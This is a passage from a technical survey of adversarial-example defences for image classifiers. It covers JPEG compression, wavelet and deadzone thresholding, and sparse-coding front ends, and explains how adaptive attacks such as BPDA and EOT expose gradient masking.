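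*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) works on the attacker's side, perturbing personal photographs to stop others from training deepfake generators on them. It uses a differentiable JPEG layer to help move the perturbation into low and middle frequencies that survive compression. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) proposes learned compression as a defence, with neural networks replacing JPEG's DCT.

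JPEG has become a standard baseline defence for models that read both images and text. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a text-based defence for such models, tested JPEG on two benchmarks. JPEG raised the score under attack from 0.25 to 0.51 on one and from 0.45 to 0.68 on the other. PDA alone did clearly better than JPEG alone, and combining the two gave 0.61 and 0.77. Compression evidently still removes part of a perturbation when the classifier is a much larger model.

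*DRIFT* (2026) extends the test to models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Its attack places an adversarial patch in the image, so the small per-pixel budget assumed so far does not apply. In two of the four task collections, at JPEG quality 75 and above, the patch still made the robot fail 75–100% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. At quality 50 the patch's success rate was only 2%, but it rose to 28.7% when the attacker included JPEG in the optimisation.

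*Keep It Real* (2025) tested JPEG compression as a defence for ordinary image classification. The defended classifier was 70.30% accurate on clean images and 65.68% accurate under black-box PGD, but only 8.72% accurate under white-box PGD.

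## Attackers who know about the transform and the threshold

Most of the good results for JPEG and wavelet shrinkage came from tests against attackers who didn't know the image would be cleaned. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such attackers extremely weak. Many older defences already withstood them, and a serious attacker would at least consider that there might be a defence. The usual test therefore gives the attacker the network, the transform and the threshold. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcomes.

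Tests with adaptive attacks have become routine, but they are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed such a test, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

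### The gradient through rounding and thresholding

An informed attacker wants to know how the loss changes when a pixel changes before the cleaning. Let x̂ be the cleaned image, T the transform, c the coefficients and η the thresholding rule. By the chain rule, the gradient is

Tᵀ D T ∇J(x̂),

where D is a diagonal table holding the slope η′(c) for each coefficient. The formula transforms the classifier's gradient, multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the rule at that point, and transforms back.

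Rounding has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, so D contains only zeros and the attacker's gradient is zero. PGD then never leaves its random starting point, and the test measures accuracy under random noise.

Hard thresholding has a slope of 1 outside the deadzone and 0 inside it. The gradient therefore passes unchanged through the retained coefficients and vanishes in the others. Soft thresholding has the same slopes. Both rules hide much less than rounding does, but they still hide what happens when a coefficient crosses the threshold. The table compares the change that the slope predicts with the actual change, for δ = 23 and a rounding step of 46:

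| Coefficient | Hard: predicted, actual | Soft: predicted, actual | Rounded: predicted, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 → 108 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| 112 → 120 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 0, 46 |
| 20 → 24 | 0, 24 | 0, 1 | 0, 46 |
| 25 → 17 | −8, −25 | −8, −2 | 0, −46 |

With hard thresholding, raising a coefficient from 20 to 24 has six times the effect it would have without a defence, even though the gradient at 20 is zero. The attacker's budget limits how many coefficients can cross the threshold. At ε = 8, a block's perturbation has an energy of at most 4,096, and raising a coefficient from zero past the threshold of 23 takes more than 529, so at most seven of the block's 64 coefficients can be raised that far at once.

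### BPDA

BPDA runs the real defence and uses a smooth stand-in only when computing gradients. For a defence that cleans images, the simplest stand-in is the identity, because the cleaned image looks much like the original. The attacker then uses ∇J(x̂) as if it were the gradient for the uncleaned pixels.

Each step is slightly wrong, so Athalye and colleagues often needed more steps than usual. When they also used the stand-in for the forward pass, the attack worked much less well or not at all, presumably because it was then aimed at a different system.

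Using the identity as the gradient of thresholding treats every coefficient as if it survives. Some of the perturbation budget therefore goes to coefficients that stay below the threshold and have no effect. But small pushes can add up over many steps until a coefficient crosses the threshold. The exact gradient is zero for coefficients below the threshold, so it gives the attacker no direction in which to push them.

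The experiments of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues on handwritten digits fit this explanation. They attacked their front end, which keeps the largest wavelet coefficients, using both the correct gradient, which passes through the retained coefficients, and the identity in its place. The identity lowered accuracy more in five of six attacks. Under iterated FGSM, for example, accuracy was 74.97% with the identity and 79.88% with the correct gradient. A test that uses only the correct gradient can therefore overstate robustness.

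BPDA can fail too if its stand-in for the transform is poor. A defence called BaRT applies many image transformations in random order, and its designers claimed 24 times the adversarial accuracy of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that BPDA was ineffective against BaRT and had made the defence look more robust than it was. The paper re-evaluated it with exact gradients and a stronger attack.

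### Perturbations that stay within the retained coefficients

Shaham and colleagues derived an attack for defences that keep a known set of basis functions. Their filtered gradient attack changes only the retained coefficients. If the columns of D_r are the retained basis functions, the chain rule gives D_rᵀ∇J as the gradient for those coefficients. Converting it back to pixels gives

D_r D_rᵀ ∇J,

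which is the ordinary gradient with everything removed that the defence would delete. When the retained functions are coarse, the perturbation is smoother than usual.

Thresholding can't remove a perturbation that lies entirely within the basis functions it retains. As long as every retained coefficient stays above the threshold in magnitude, hard thresholding returns the thresholded original image plus the whole perturbation.

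Raising the threshold δ doesn't help until it is high enough to remove parts of the picture itself. In the strong edge from the earlier examples, the largest coefficient has a magnitude of 435. An attacker who lowers the contrast by 8 grey levels on each side reduces it to 377. To make the two versions equal, δ would have to be at least 435, which deletes the main component of the edge. A cleverer rule faces the same difficulty, because 377 is also an ordinary value for a clean edge with less contrast. Any rule that changed 377 back to 435 would do the same to that clean edge, making it indistinguishable from the strong one.

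The geometry also shows how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. Suppose the classifier is roughly linear near the image, the retained set doesn't change, and the budget limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. Let s be the share of the gradient's energy that lies in the retained coefficients. An uninformed attacker follows the whole gradient, and the defence reduces the effect to s times its undefended size. An informed attacker follows only the retained part of the gradient and achieves √s times the undefended effect.

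If the gradient's energy is spread evenly and 6 of 64 coefficients survive, these factors are 9% and 31%. To hold the informed attacker to 10%, the defence would have to reduce s to 1%, which is less than one coefficient per block, so some blocks would lose even their means.

Perturbations can also remain harmful after much of them is removed, even when the attacker did not plan for it. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) removed parts of the perturbation without altering the underlying ImageNet photographs, which no real defence could do. Deleting a random 80% of an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images.

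When PGD perturbations were split into four wavelet bands and the coarse band was removed, accuracy was 2% at a budget of 8 and 18% at a budget of 1. It recovered to 70–72% only when two of the three detail bands were removed as well.

### JPEG and wavelet defences against informed attackers

Shaham and colleagues found that JPEG did best in two single-step white-box tests, BPDA and the filtered gradient attack. The filtered gradient attack didn't quite target the right coefficients. With JPEG and soft thresholding, which coefficients are kept depends on the image, but Shaham and colleagues applied the cleaning to the gradient itself, which keeps the coefficients that are large in the gradient.

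Athalye and colleagues studied the five image transformations of Guo and colleagues, including JPEG, total variation minimisation and quilting. The best of these had kept more than 60% accuracy at a normalised ℓ2 distance of 0.01, a typical change of about one grey level. At the same distance, attacks that took the transformation into account reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0%. Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, also succeeded every time. BPDA with the identity was enough to defeat the JPEG defence.

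Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation and measured how much the attacker needs to know about the quality setting. They used a ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and iterated FGSM with a budget of 3. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Attack computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
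| No attack | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| The network without JPEG | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| Quality 50 only | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| All four cases together | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

An attack designed for JPEG quality 50 almost always works at that quality, but at quality 25 it does no better than an attack that ignores JPEG. Keeping the quality setting secret therefore seems to help only against attackers who haven't prepared for several settings at once. Preparing for several settings made the perturbations only about 8% longer in ℓ2. In targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 7, preparing for four cases raised the success rate at quality 25 from 0.1% to 69.1%.

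SHIELD, which chooses a JPEG quality at random for every block, was meant to resist this kind of preparation. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), several of whom helped design SHIELD, tested it on 1,000 images using targeted PGD with a budget of 16. Without an attack, SHIELD classified 63.3% of these images correctly. To handle the randomness, the attack averaged the networks' scores over the four possible qualities.

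| What the attacker knows | Accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the network architecture | 38.1% | 0% |
| Also the defence and its settings, but no weights | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

In the middle case, the attacker trained four substitute networks on compressed images. This lowered accuracy almost as much as having access to one of SHIELD's own four networks, which lowered it to 20.33%. When Cornelius and colleagues trained SHIELD's networks from scratch to make their weights less alike, the targeted attack's success rate fell to 48.9%, but accuracy against a fully informed attacker was still only 2.2%.

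They also found that SHIELD's code in the original evaluation cropped each image to its centre before classifying it, which the attacks had not allowed for. Further experiments showed that the cropping accounted for a significant part of the reported robustness, so the original results don't measure the effect of compression alone.

Pixel Deflection, which adds wavelet shrinkage to random pixel replacement, did no better. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA to handle the pixel replacement and reduced the defense's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at a budget of 4, smaller than the budget in the original tests. Their targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in nine out of ten random runs.

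### The sparse Fourier defence

Bafna and colleagues doubted that an attacker could backpropagate through their algorithm for recovering images with a few corrupted pixels, because they considered the algorithm non-differentiable.

Tramèr and colleagues found that every step of the algorithm was in fact differentiable. They included it in the attacked system and ran the ℓ0 version of C&W without any other change. On MNIST, the attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

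This result is consistent with the recovery theorem, whose conditions don't cover even one changed pixel at the settings used for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues add that the original claim of over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels should have raised doubts, because other work had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to change which digit a person sees.

### Randomness, cost and uninformed attackers

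Several defenders expected randomness to stop an informed attacker. Guo and colleagues considered it particularly important that the attacker couldn't know the random choices, and Das and colleagues randomised JPEG for much the same reason. Attackers usually respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws to find a perturbation that works for most of them. Athalye and colleagues used it against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had called an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0% at a budget of 8, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

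Choosing the defense's settings at random helps only if they differ so much that no single small perturbation works against most of them. SHIELD's JPEG quality settings don't differ enough, since a change of 8 in a low-frequency coefficient may survive all but the coarsest one.

Bafna and colleagues proposed another kind of randomness, starting their algorithm from random values, but didn't use it in their experiments. It may not help much, because where their theorem applies, the estimates end up close to the same answer from any starting point, so little of the randomness would remain in the recovered image.

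Another reply is that the defence at least makes attacks take more computation. BPDA needs extra steps, and EOT needs many gradients per step. Athalye and colleagues don't accept this as robustness. The same harmful perturbation still exists within the budget, even if an attack takes ten seconds to find it instead of one. The delay may still matter to someone who faces huge numbers of attacks, but it should then be reported as added computing time, not as higher accuracy.

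The strongest argument for these defences is that attackers may lack information. A company can keep network weights secret on its servers, and in the SHIELD tests no targeted attack succeeded without them. Cornelius and colleagues point out that this can matter for authentication, where a targeted attack might let someone impersonate a specific user, though an untargeted one might be enough to pass as any authorised user. But SHIELD still misclassified more than three quarters of the images when the attacker knew only the method and its settings. There are also few enough known defences that an attacker could try them all.

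Shin and Song's results weaken the case further, because their combined attack works whether or not the defender applies JPEG compression, so the attacker doesn't have to find out. Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defences that fail against informed attackers also tend to fail in black-box tests.

### Warning signs of masked gradients

A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the perturbations that work. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

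- One-step attacks do as well as repeated ones, or better. Repeated attacks are stronger in principle, so they have probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations where gradient-based attacks find none.
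- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.

A useful check is to give the attacker a budget of half the pixel range, which is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, so that no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one defence, a group of networks voting through an error-correcting code, still reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. Its designers had taken the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking. Unstable arithmetic in the last layers had made the attack less effective, and an attack that avoided it reduced accuracy at a budget of 8 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

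The first sign, a one-step attack outperforming an iterated one, is meaningful only if the attack includes the defence. When Shin and Song's attacks ignored JPEG, one-step FGSM with a budget of 3 left 35.4% accuracy at quality 25, while the iterated version left 44.2%. The iterated attack had fitted its perturbation more closely to the model without JPEG, and the perturbation was also only half as long in ℓ2. When the attacks included JPEG, the iterated version was stronger, leaving 10.6% accuracy compared with 15.0% for one-step FGSM.

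A defence can pass these checks and still look more robust than it is. Against the wavelet front end of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, iterated FGSM reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, as expected. It also seemed to have reached its limit, since 100 steps left 75.13% accuracy and 1,000 steps left 74.97%. Yet PGD with 100 random starts reduced accuracy to 61.04%.

Even 61.04% may overstate the front end's accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues studied a network that keeps only the k largest values in each layer, much as the front end keeps the largest coefficients. The network's loss is nearly flat over tiny distances and jumps whenever the set of largest values changes, so the gradient at a single point gives little information about the loss nearby. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 nearby points at each step reduced the network's accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0%. The tests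 of the wavelet front end did not include such averaging. However, the front end selects coefficients only once, so its loss may be much less jagged.

Masking can also undermine adversarial training, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest combining with their front end. If the attack used in training can't find the harmful perturbations, the network doesn't learn to resist them. The adversarially trained version of the k-largest network had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% at a budget of 8, and the averaged attack reduced it to 0.16%. Athalye and colleagues found a milder case in a defence that converts each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, this defence kept 30% accuracy at the same budget, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

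## Learned dictionaries with worst-case deadzones

A fixed transform with an ordinary threshold leaves any part of a perturbation that falls on a retained coefficient unchanged. Some later defences instead use patterns learned from images. One of them also sets the threshold for the worst case and discards the magnitude of every retained coefficient.

### Fitting the patterns to images

To learn a dictionary D, a program adjusts its patterns, or atoms, along with the coefficients aᵢ of many small patches xᵢ of clean images. It looks for the combination that copies the patches well with few coefficients:

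min over D and all aᵢ of Σ [ ½‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖₂² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ]

Every atom must have length one. Otherwise, longer atoms with smaller coefficients could give the same reconstruction with a lower penalty λ‖aᵢ‖₁. The usual method alternates between two easier problems, finding the best coefficients for the current atoms and then the best atoms for those coefficients.

Having more atoms than pixels makes sparse descriptions easier to find. With one atom per pixel, a patch of two pixels, both at grey level 10, needs two coefficients of 10, for a penalty of 20λ. With a third atom, (1, 1)/√2, it needs only one coefficient of 14.1, for a penalty of 14.1λ. Such a dictionary can also hold a separate atom for an edge at each position, which an orthonormal basis can't do because edges one pixel apart are too similar to be orthogonal.

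This similarity between atoms matters when a defence takes the inner product of the patch with each atom instead of searching for sparse coefficients. If two atoms have an inner product of 0.8 and the patch is 100 times the first, the sparse coefficients are 100 and 0, but the inner products with the patch are 100 and 80.

### A small dictionary that rebuilds the image

*Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Sun, Tsai and colleagues, 2018) places a "sparse transformation layer" in front of the classifier. The layer finds sparse coefficients for 64 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, which can appear anywhere in the image, and passes the rebuilt image to the classifier. Sun and colleagues prefer few filters because a large dictionary also learns fine patterns that can reproduce a perturbation. In their tests, more filters raised accuracy on clean images and lowered it on attacked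 ones. Although there are only 64 filters, each can appear at 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, which gives 65,536 possible coefficients for 3,072 colour values.

To describe varied images with few filters, they sorted the training images into clusters and learned one dictionary per cluster. On CIFAR-10 this changed accuracy by less than a point. They also retrained the classifier on rebuilt images. Accuracy is in per cent, at a normalised ℓ2 distance of 0.04 for CIFAR-10 and 0.06 for ImageNet:

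| Dataset and defence | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | C&W |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, none | 92.98 | 65.23 | 18.03 | 9.36 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse layer | 90.11 | 87.15 | 88.03 | 89.04 |
| ImageNet, none | 76.1 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, sparse layer | 72.1 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 67.7 |

These attacks did not take the layer into account, but Yuan and He list the CIFAR-10 figures in a table of white-box results, which makes the layer look much stronger than it is. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the layer is highly susceptible to white-box attacks and that it succeeds partly because its gradient is hard to compute.

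With the layer and adversarial training combined, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42% under BPDA with a budget of 8. Yuan and He list this figure next to 47% for adversarial training without the layer. The networks differ, but the comparison provides no evidence that the layer helped. On ImageNet, BPDA reduced accuracy to 1%.

A simpler attack changed the sparse coefficients directly and built the attacked image from them, so the perturbation consisted of patterns that the layer can reproduce. One FGSM step on the coefficients, at a distance of 0.04, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 25.15%, compared with 87.15% under ordinary FGSM.

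### A large dictionary that keeps only signs

The encoder that Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* makes no attempt to rebuild each patch. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, simplified it by removing its random element. On CIFAR-10 the simpler version cuts the image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels. Each patch has 48 colour values, and the dictionary has 500 atoms. The encoder treats every patch x as follows:

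1. Multiply the patch by each atom d to get 500 coefficients, c = dᵀx.
2. Keep the T largest in magnitude and set the others to zero. The main experiments use T = 15.
3. Set a remaining coefficient to zero if |c| < βε‖d‖₁, where β is greater than 1. The experiments use β = 3.
4. Replace every coefficient that is left by its sign, multiplied by ‖d‖₁.

A small network called the decoder turns the resulting codes into an array the size of the original image, and an ordinary classifier takes that array as input. The decoder and classifier are trained together on clean images only.

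The threshold in step 3 comes from the Hölder bound, which limits the change in c to ε‖d‖₁ for a perturbation budget of ε. For an atom with ‖d‖₁ = 6 and a budget of 8, c can change by at most 48, and the threshold is 144.

This deadzone is very wide. If every value in a patch is less than 24 grey levels from a common value, no atom whose entries sum to zero can pass the threshold. The weak edge and fine texture from the earlier examples therefore disappear, except for any part that atoms responding to overall brightness can represent.

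### Why a retained sign cannot flip

Suppose a clean coefficient c is positive and passes the threshold, so c ≥ βε‖d‖₁. After an attack within the budget, its value is

c + dᵀe ≥ βε‖d‖₁ − ε‖d‖₁ = (β − 1)ε‖d‖₁ > 0.

The attacked coefficient is still positive, so the encoder outputs either +‖d‖₁ or zero. The same argument applies to negative coefficients, with the signs reversed.

The condition β > 1 is stricter than this result needs. To flip the sign of an output, an attack has to move the coefficient across the whole deadzone, from βε‖d‖₁ to −βε‖d‖₁, a change of 2βε‖d‖₁, so β > ½ would be enough. With β = 3 and a threshold set for ε = 8, an attacker would need a budget of 48 grey levels to flip the sign.

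The attacker can still turn entries on or off. For the atom with ‖d‖₁ = 6, four cases compare the encoder with hard thresholding at the same δ of 144:

| Coefficient, clean → attacked | Hard thresholding | Encoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| 250 → 298 | 250 → 298 | 6 → 6 |
| 60 → 108 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 170 → 130 | 170 → 0 | 6 → 0 |
| 120 → 150 | 0 → 150 | 0 → 6 |

In the first row, a perturbation of 48 to a large coefficient survives hard thresholding, but the encoder removes it because 250 and 298 give the same output. Keeping only signs can thus make a strong edge and a slightly weakened copy identical, which a deadzone can do only by deleting the edge. But the encoder's output also no longer distinguishes strong edges from moderate ones.

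With the threshold alone, only coefficients between 96 and 192 would be vulnerable, since a change of 48 can't move any others across 144. Because of step 2, a coefficient of 250 can also drop out if it ranks fifteenth and the attacker raises another atom's coefficient above it. The set of retained entries is therefore not guaranteed to stay the same, and the guarantee about signs doesn't extend to the classifier's final answer.

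### Results against adversarial training

Bakiskan and colleagues compared the 2021 encoder with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that balances clean and adversarial accuracy. All used the same small ResNet-32. The ℓ∞ attacks had a budget of 8, the ℓ2 attack could change an image by a length of 153 grey levels, and the ℓ1 attack could make changes adding up to 7,650. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is in per cent:

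| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, PGD | ℓ∞, C&W loss | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 79.41 | 43.27 | 42.03 | 52.09 | 19.98 |
| TRADES | 75.17 | 45.79 | 42.87 | 51.35 | 21.15 |
| Encoder, T = 15 | 85.45 | 37.33 | 37.35 | 60.47 | 47.13 |

The encoder was six points more accurate than adversarial training on clean images and about five or six points less accurate under the ℓ∞ attacks. It did much better than adversarial training under the other two norms. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that every attack affects the encoder in the same way, by turning entries on or off, whereas the adversarially trained networks had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

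Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack depended heavily on how many times the attack restarted from a new random point. It was 46.89% with 10 restarts, which would have beaten adversarial training, and 38.43% with 100. Also letting gradients pass through the 30 largest coefficients instead of 15 lowered it to the final 37.33%. More steps did not replace restarts, since accuracy was still 57.13% after 1,000 steps from a single start.

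An attack that improves this much with luck has probably not found the worst perturbations. The detailed results also suggest this. At T = 20, passing gradients through extra coefficients weakened the 100-restart attack, leaving accuracy at 37.25% instead of 32.63%. Bakiskan and colleagues also tried averaging the gradient over 40 nearby points, which lowered accuracy by less than half a point, but the attack that broke the related k-largest network averaged over 20,000. They tuned their attacks mainly on the ℓ∞ norm, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 scores may be even less reliable.

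### The transfer attack on the earlier version

The 2020 encoder kept the 50 largest coefficients of each patch, then dropped each of them with 95% probability, so at most 2.5 survived on average. Bakiskan and colleagues hoped that coefficients an attacker had switched on would usually be dropped, and that a classifier used to missing coefficients would tolerate the loss of others. The defense classified 80.06% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under their best direct white-box attack, it classified 61.28% correctly, far more than adversarial training did.

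They then found a stronger attack, which kept the encoder but replaced the decoder with one trained to reproduce the original picture, followed by its own classifier. They attacked this substitute with PGD, treating the encoder and decoder together as the identity when computing gradients, and ran the resulting images through the real system. Accuracy fell from 61.28% to 39.53%, slightly below the 42.05% of adversarial training. The attack was probably stronger because it has to change which entries survive, and it is easier to find how to do that with a decoder that reproduces the picture. Consistent with this, the transferred perturbations corrupted a larger share of patches.

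The same attack changes the verdict on the encoder's parts:

| Version | Clean | Direct white-box | Transfer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 80.06 | 61.28 | 39.53 |
| Without threshold and signs | 81.68 | 38.48 | 37.95 |
| Without random dropping | 76.93 | 76.61 | 34.68 |

The worst-case threshold and the signs add 23 points under the direct attack but only 1.6 under the transfer attack. Most of their apparent benefit therefore came from making gradients less useful to the attacker. The version without random dropping lost almost nothing under the direct attack, which is an even clearer case of gradient masking.

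The encoder did better on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At a budget of 8, its accuracy under the transfer attack was 65.45%, compared with 53.32% for adversarial training and 59.46% for TRADES. Clean accuracy was about 80% for all three. But Imagenette has only 9,469 training images, and Bakiskan and colleagues note that this may have limited adversarial training's performance.

### Guarantees for sparse codes

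Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, prove conditions under which a perturbation cannot change a classifier's answer. In their model, a linear classifier reads the sparse code φ(x), the coefficients that minimise the dictionary-learning objective for a single image x and a fixed dictionary D. If D is orthonormal, φ is soft thresholding at λ, and two codes are never further apart than their images. With more atoms than pixels, a small change can switch the code from one set of similar atoms to another, so the proof needs a measure of how close unused atoms are to coming into use. Let r = x − Dφ(x) be the residual. Then |dᵀr| equals λ for every atom d in use and is at most λ for the others. The encoder gap τ is the (s + 1)-th smallest value of λ − |dᵀr|, so for all but s atoms, |dᵀr| is at least τ below the level needed for use.

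If an attack has ℓ2 length at most ν and τ > 2ν, then

‖φ(x + e) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ν / √(1 − η).

The number η says how far any s atoms are from being at right angles, with 0 for an orthonormal set. Let ρ be the correct class's lead over the next class, and W the largest distance between the weights of two classes. The lead can shrink by at most Wν/√(1 − η), so the answer is safe as long as

ν ≤ min( τ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/W ).

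η is usually impractical to compute exactly, but it is at most (s − 1) times the largest correlation between any two atoms. One test dictionary has 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a largest correlation of 0.054. For s = 15 this gives η ≤ 0.756, so the code moves at most about twice as far as the image. For s = 20 the bound on η exceeds 1 and no longer limits how far the code can move.

Larger dictionaries fare worse. Bakiskan and colleagues' dictionary has 500 atoms in 48 dimensions. Any dictionary of that size has at least one pair of atoms with a correlation of 0.137 or more, so this estimate fails beyond s = 8. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also links the robustness of sparse coding to low correlation between atoms. Sulam and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes atoms towards right angles, but *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) cautions that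 this may help less as the dictionary grows. Keeping correlation low is even harder for filters that slide across an image, because shifted copies of one filter overlap.

On 200 MNIST test images, Sulam and colleagues certified about as many answers as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Their certificate needs no noisy copies and holds with certainty. But τ can't exceed λ, so no certificate covers perturbations longer than λ/2. Their theory scales images to a length of at most one, and the two models had λ = 0.2 and 0.3, so the limits were 0.1 and 0.15. Raising λ raises the limit but makes the codes cruder.

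### Sparse coding inside the network

Later work moved sparse coding from the front of the classifier into its layers. In *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced convolutional layers with layers that compute a sparse code. Their networks performed as well as ordinary ones on clean images. When the input was noisy, the researchers raised λ at test time. They reported better robustness to both random noise and adversarial perturbations.

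Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, tested a ResNet-18 of this type on CIFAR-10 and did not confirm the claimed adversarial robustness. Tuning λ instead of keeping it fixed raised accuracy under the heaviest random noise from 23.83% to 33.43%, but under adaptive PGD with a budget of 8 it raised accuracy only from 0.01% to 0.13%.

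Hou and colleagues blame the squared error in the sparse coding objective because it gives large deviations too much influence. Their "elastic" layer replaces part of the squared error with the absolute error, and they combine this layer with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a budget of 8. PORT and HAT are more advanced forms of adversarial training.

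| Training method | Ordinary layers | Sparse coding | Elastic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD adversarial training | 42.14 | 43.70 | 52.90 |
| TRADES | 36.40 | 34.90 | 47.20 |
| PORT | 55.14 | 54.00 | 56.30 |
| HAT | 53.16 | 54.30 | 59.07 |

The elastic layer helped every time, by 1 to 11 points, while plain sparse coding made little difference. Hou and colleagues also tried BPDA, gradient-free attacks and perturbations from other networks, so gradient masking is less likely to explain the gain than it was for the earlier encoders. But the gain adds to that of adversarial training, which the earlier encoders were meant to replace.

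Bakiskan and colleagues had suggested spreading their method over several layers. Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (*Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, 2022) did something similar in the first six blocks of a VGG-16, training each block to produce a few strong outputs and setting the weak ones to zero. Without adversarial training, this raised accuracy at a budget of only 2 from 10.4% to 21.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 87.3%. Accuracy under random noise rose far more, from 26.6% to 64.0%.

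In a recent successor, *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) learn a separate threshold λ for each layer, then readjust it using 100 unlabelled noisy images. With all layers replaced, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.65% on clean images and 68.34% under Gaussian noise, compared with 95.54% and 44.43% for an ordinary ResNet-18. They tested robustness with random noise, against which Dai and colleagues' layers also did well.

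## Restoring the image after the deadzone

Thresholding deletes faint parts of the image along with the perturbation, so some defences add a trained network to restore the lost detail. Yuan and He use the deadzone only as a first stage and then rebuild the image over several rounds.

### Yuan and He's cleaning network

The attacked image passes through five stages:

1. A convolutional layer P, with learned filters, processes the image.
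2. The "transformed deadzone layer" applies an orthonormal transform, such as the blockwise DCT, and hard thresholding. Call the result X̃.
3. A generative cleaning network G produces a first estimate X̄₁ of the clean image.
4. This estimate goes back into G together with X̃, and G produces the next one: X̄ₖ₊₁ = G(W[V(X̃), U(X̄ₖ)]). Here U, V and W are small convolutional networks that bring the two inputs into a common form.
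5. A fusion network Γ merges each new estimate into a running result: X̂ₖ₊₁ = Γ(X̂ₖ, X̄ₖ).

The classifier receives the last fused image. Because P is learned, training can make its output larger or smaller relative to δ, so δ alone doesn't determine which details survive.

Yuan and He trained the networks with three rounds of feedback and a loss that gives equal weight to three terms:

- The perceptual loss, ‖F(X) − F(X̂ₖ)‖², compares the clean image X with the fused image after both have passed through F, the feature layers of a pretrained VGG-19. Small perturbations often cause large changes in such features.
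- The "adversarial loss", ‖X̄ₖ₊₁ − X‖², is a plain squared pixel difference, despite its name.
- The cross-entropy loss is low when the classifier gives the fused image the correct label.

The cleaning networks were trained on images with PGD perturbations, as in adversarial training, although the classifier itself was trained normally.

Feedback can't bring back information that the deadzone has deleted, because every estimate is computed from X̃. If the deadzone turns a faintly textured block and a flat block into the same flat block, G can only estimate the missing texture from neighbouring blocks and what it learned in training. If the surviving part of a perturbation makes a ship look like a truck, G may add truck-like detail.

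### Results and ablation

Yuan and He only plot how much the deadzone shrinks the perturbation and give no average. This measure also does not account for damage to the image, since a deadzone wide enough to delete everything would reduce the perturbation to zero.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, they report these accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W | BPDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
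| None | 94.38 | 31.89 | 0.00 | 0.99 | – |
| Yuan and He | 91.65 | 88.51 | 88.61 | 90.03 | 85.77 |

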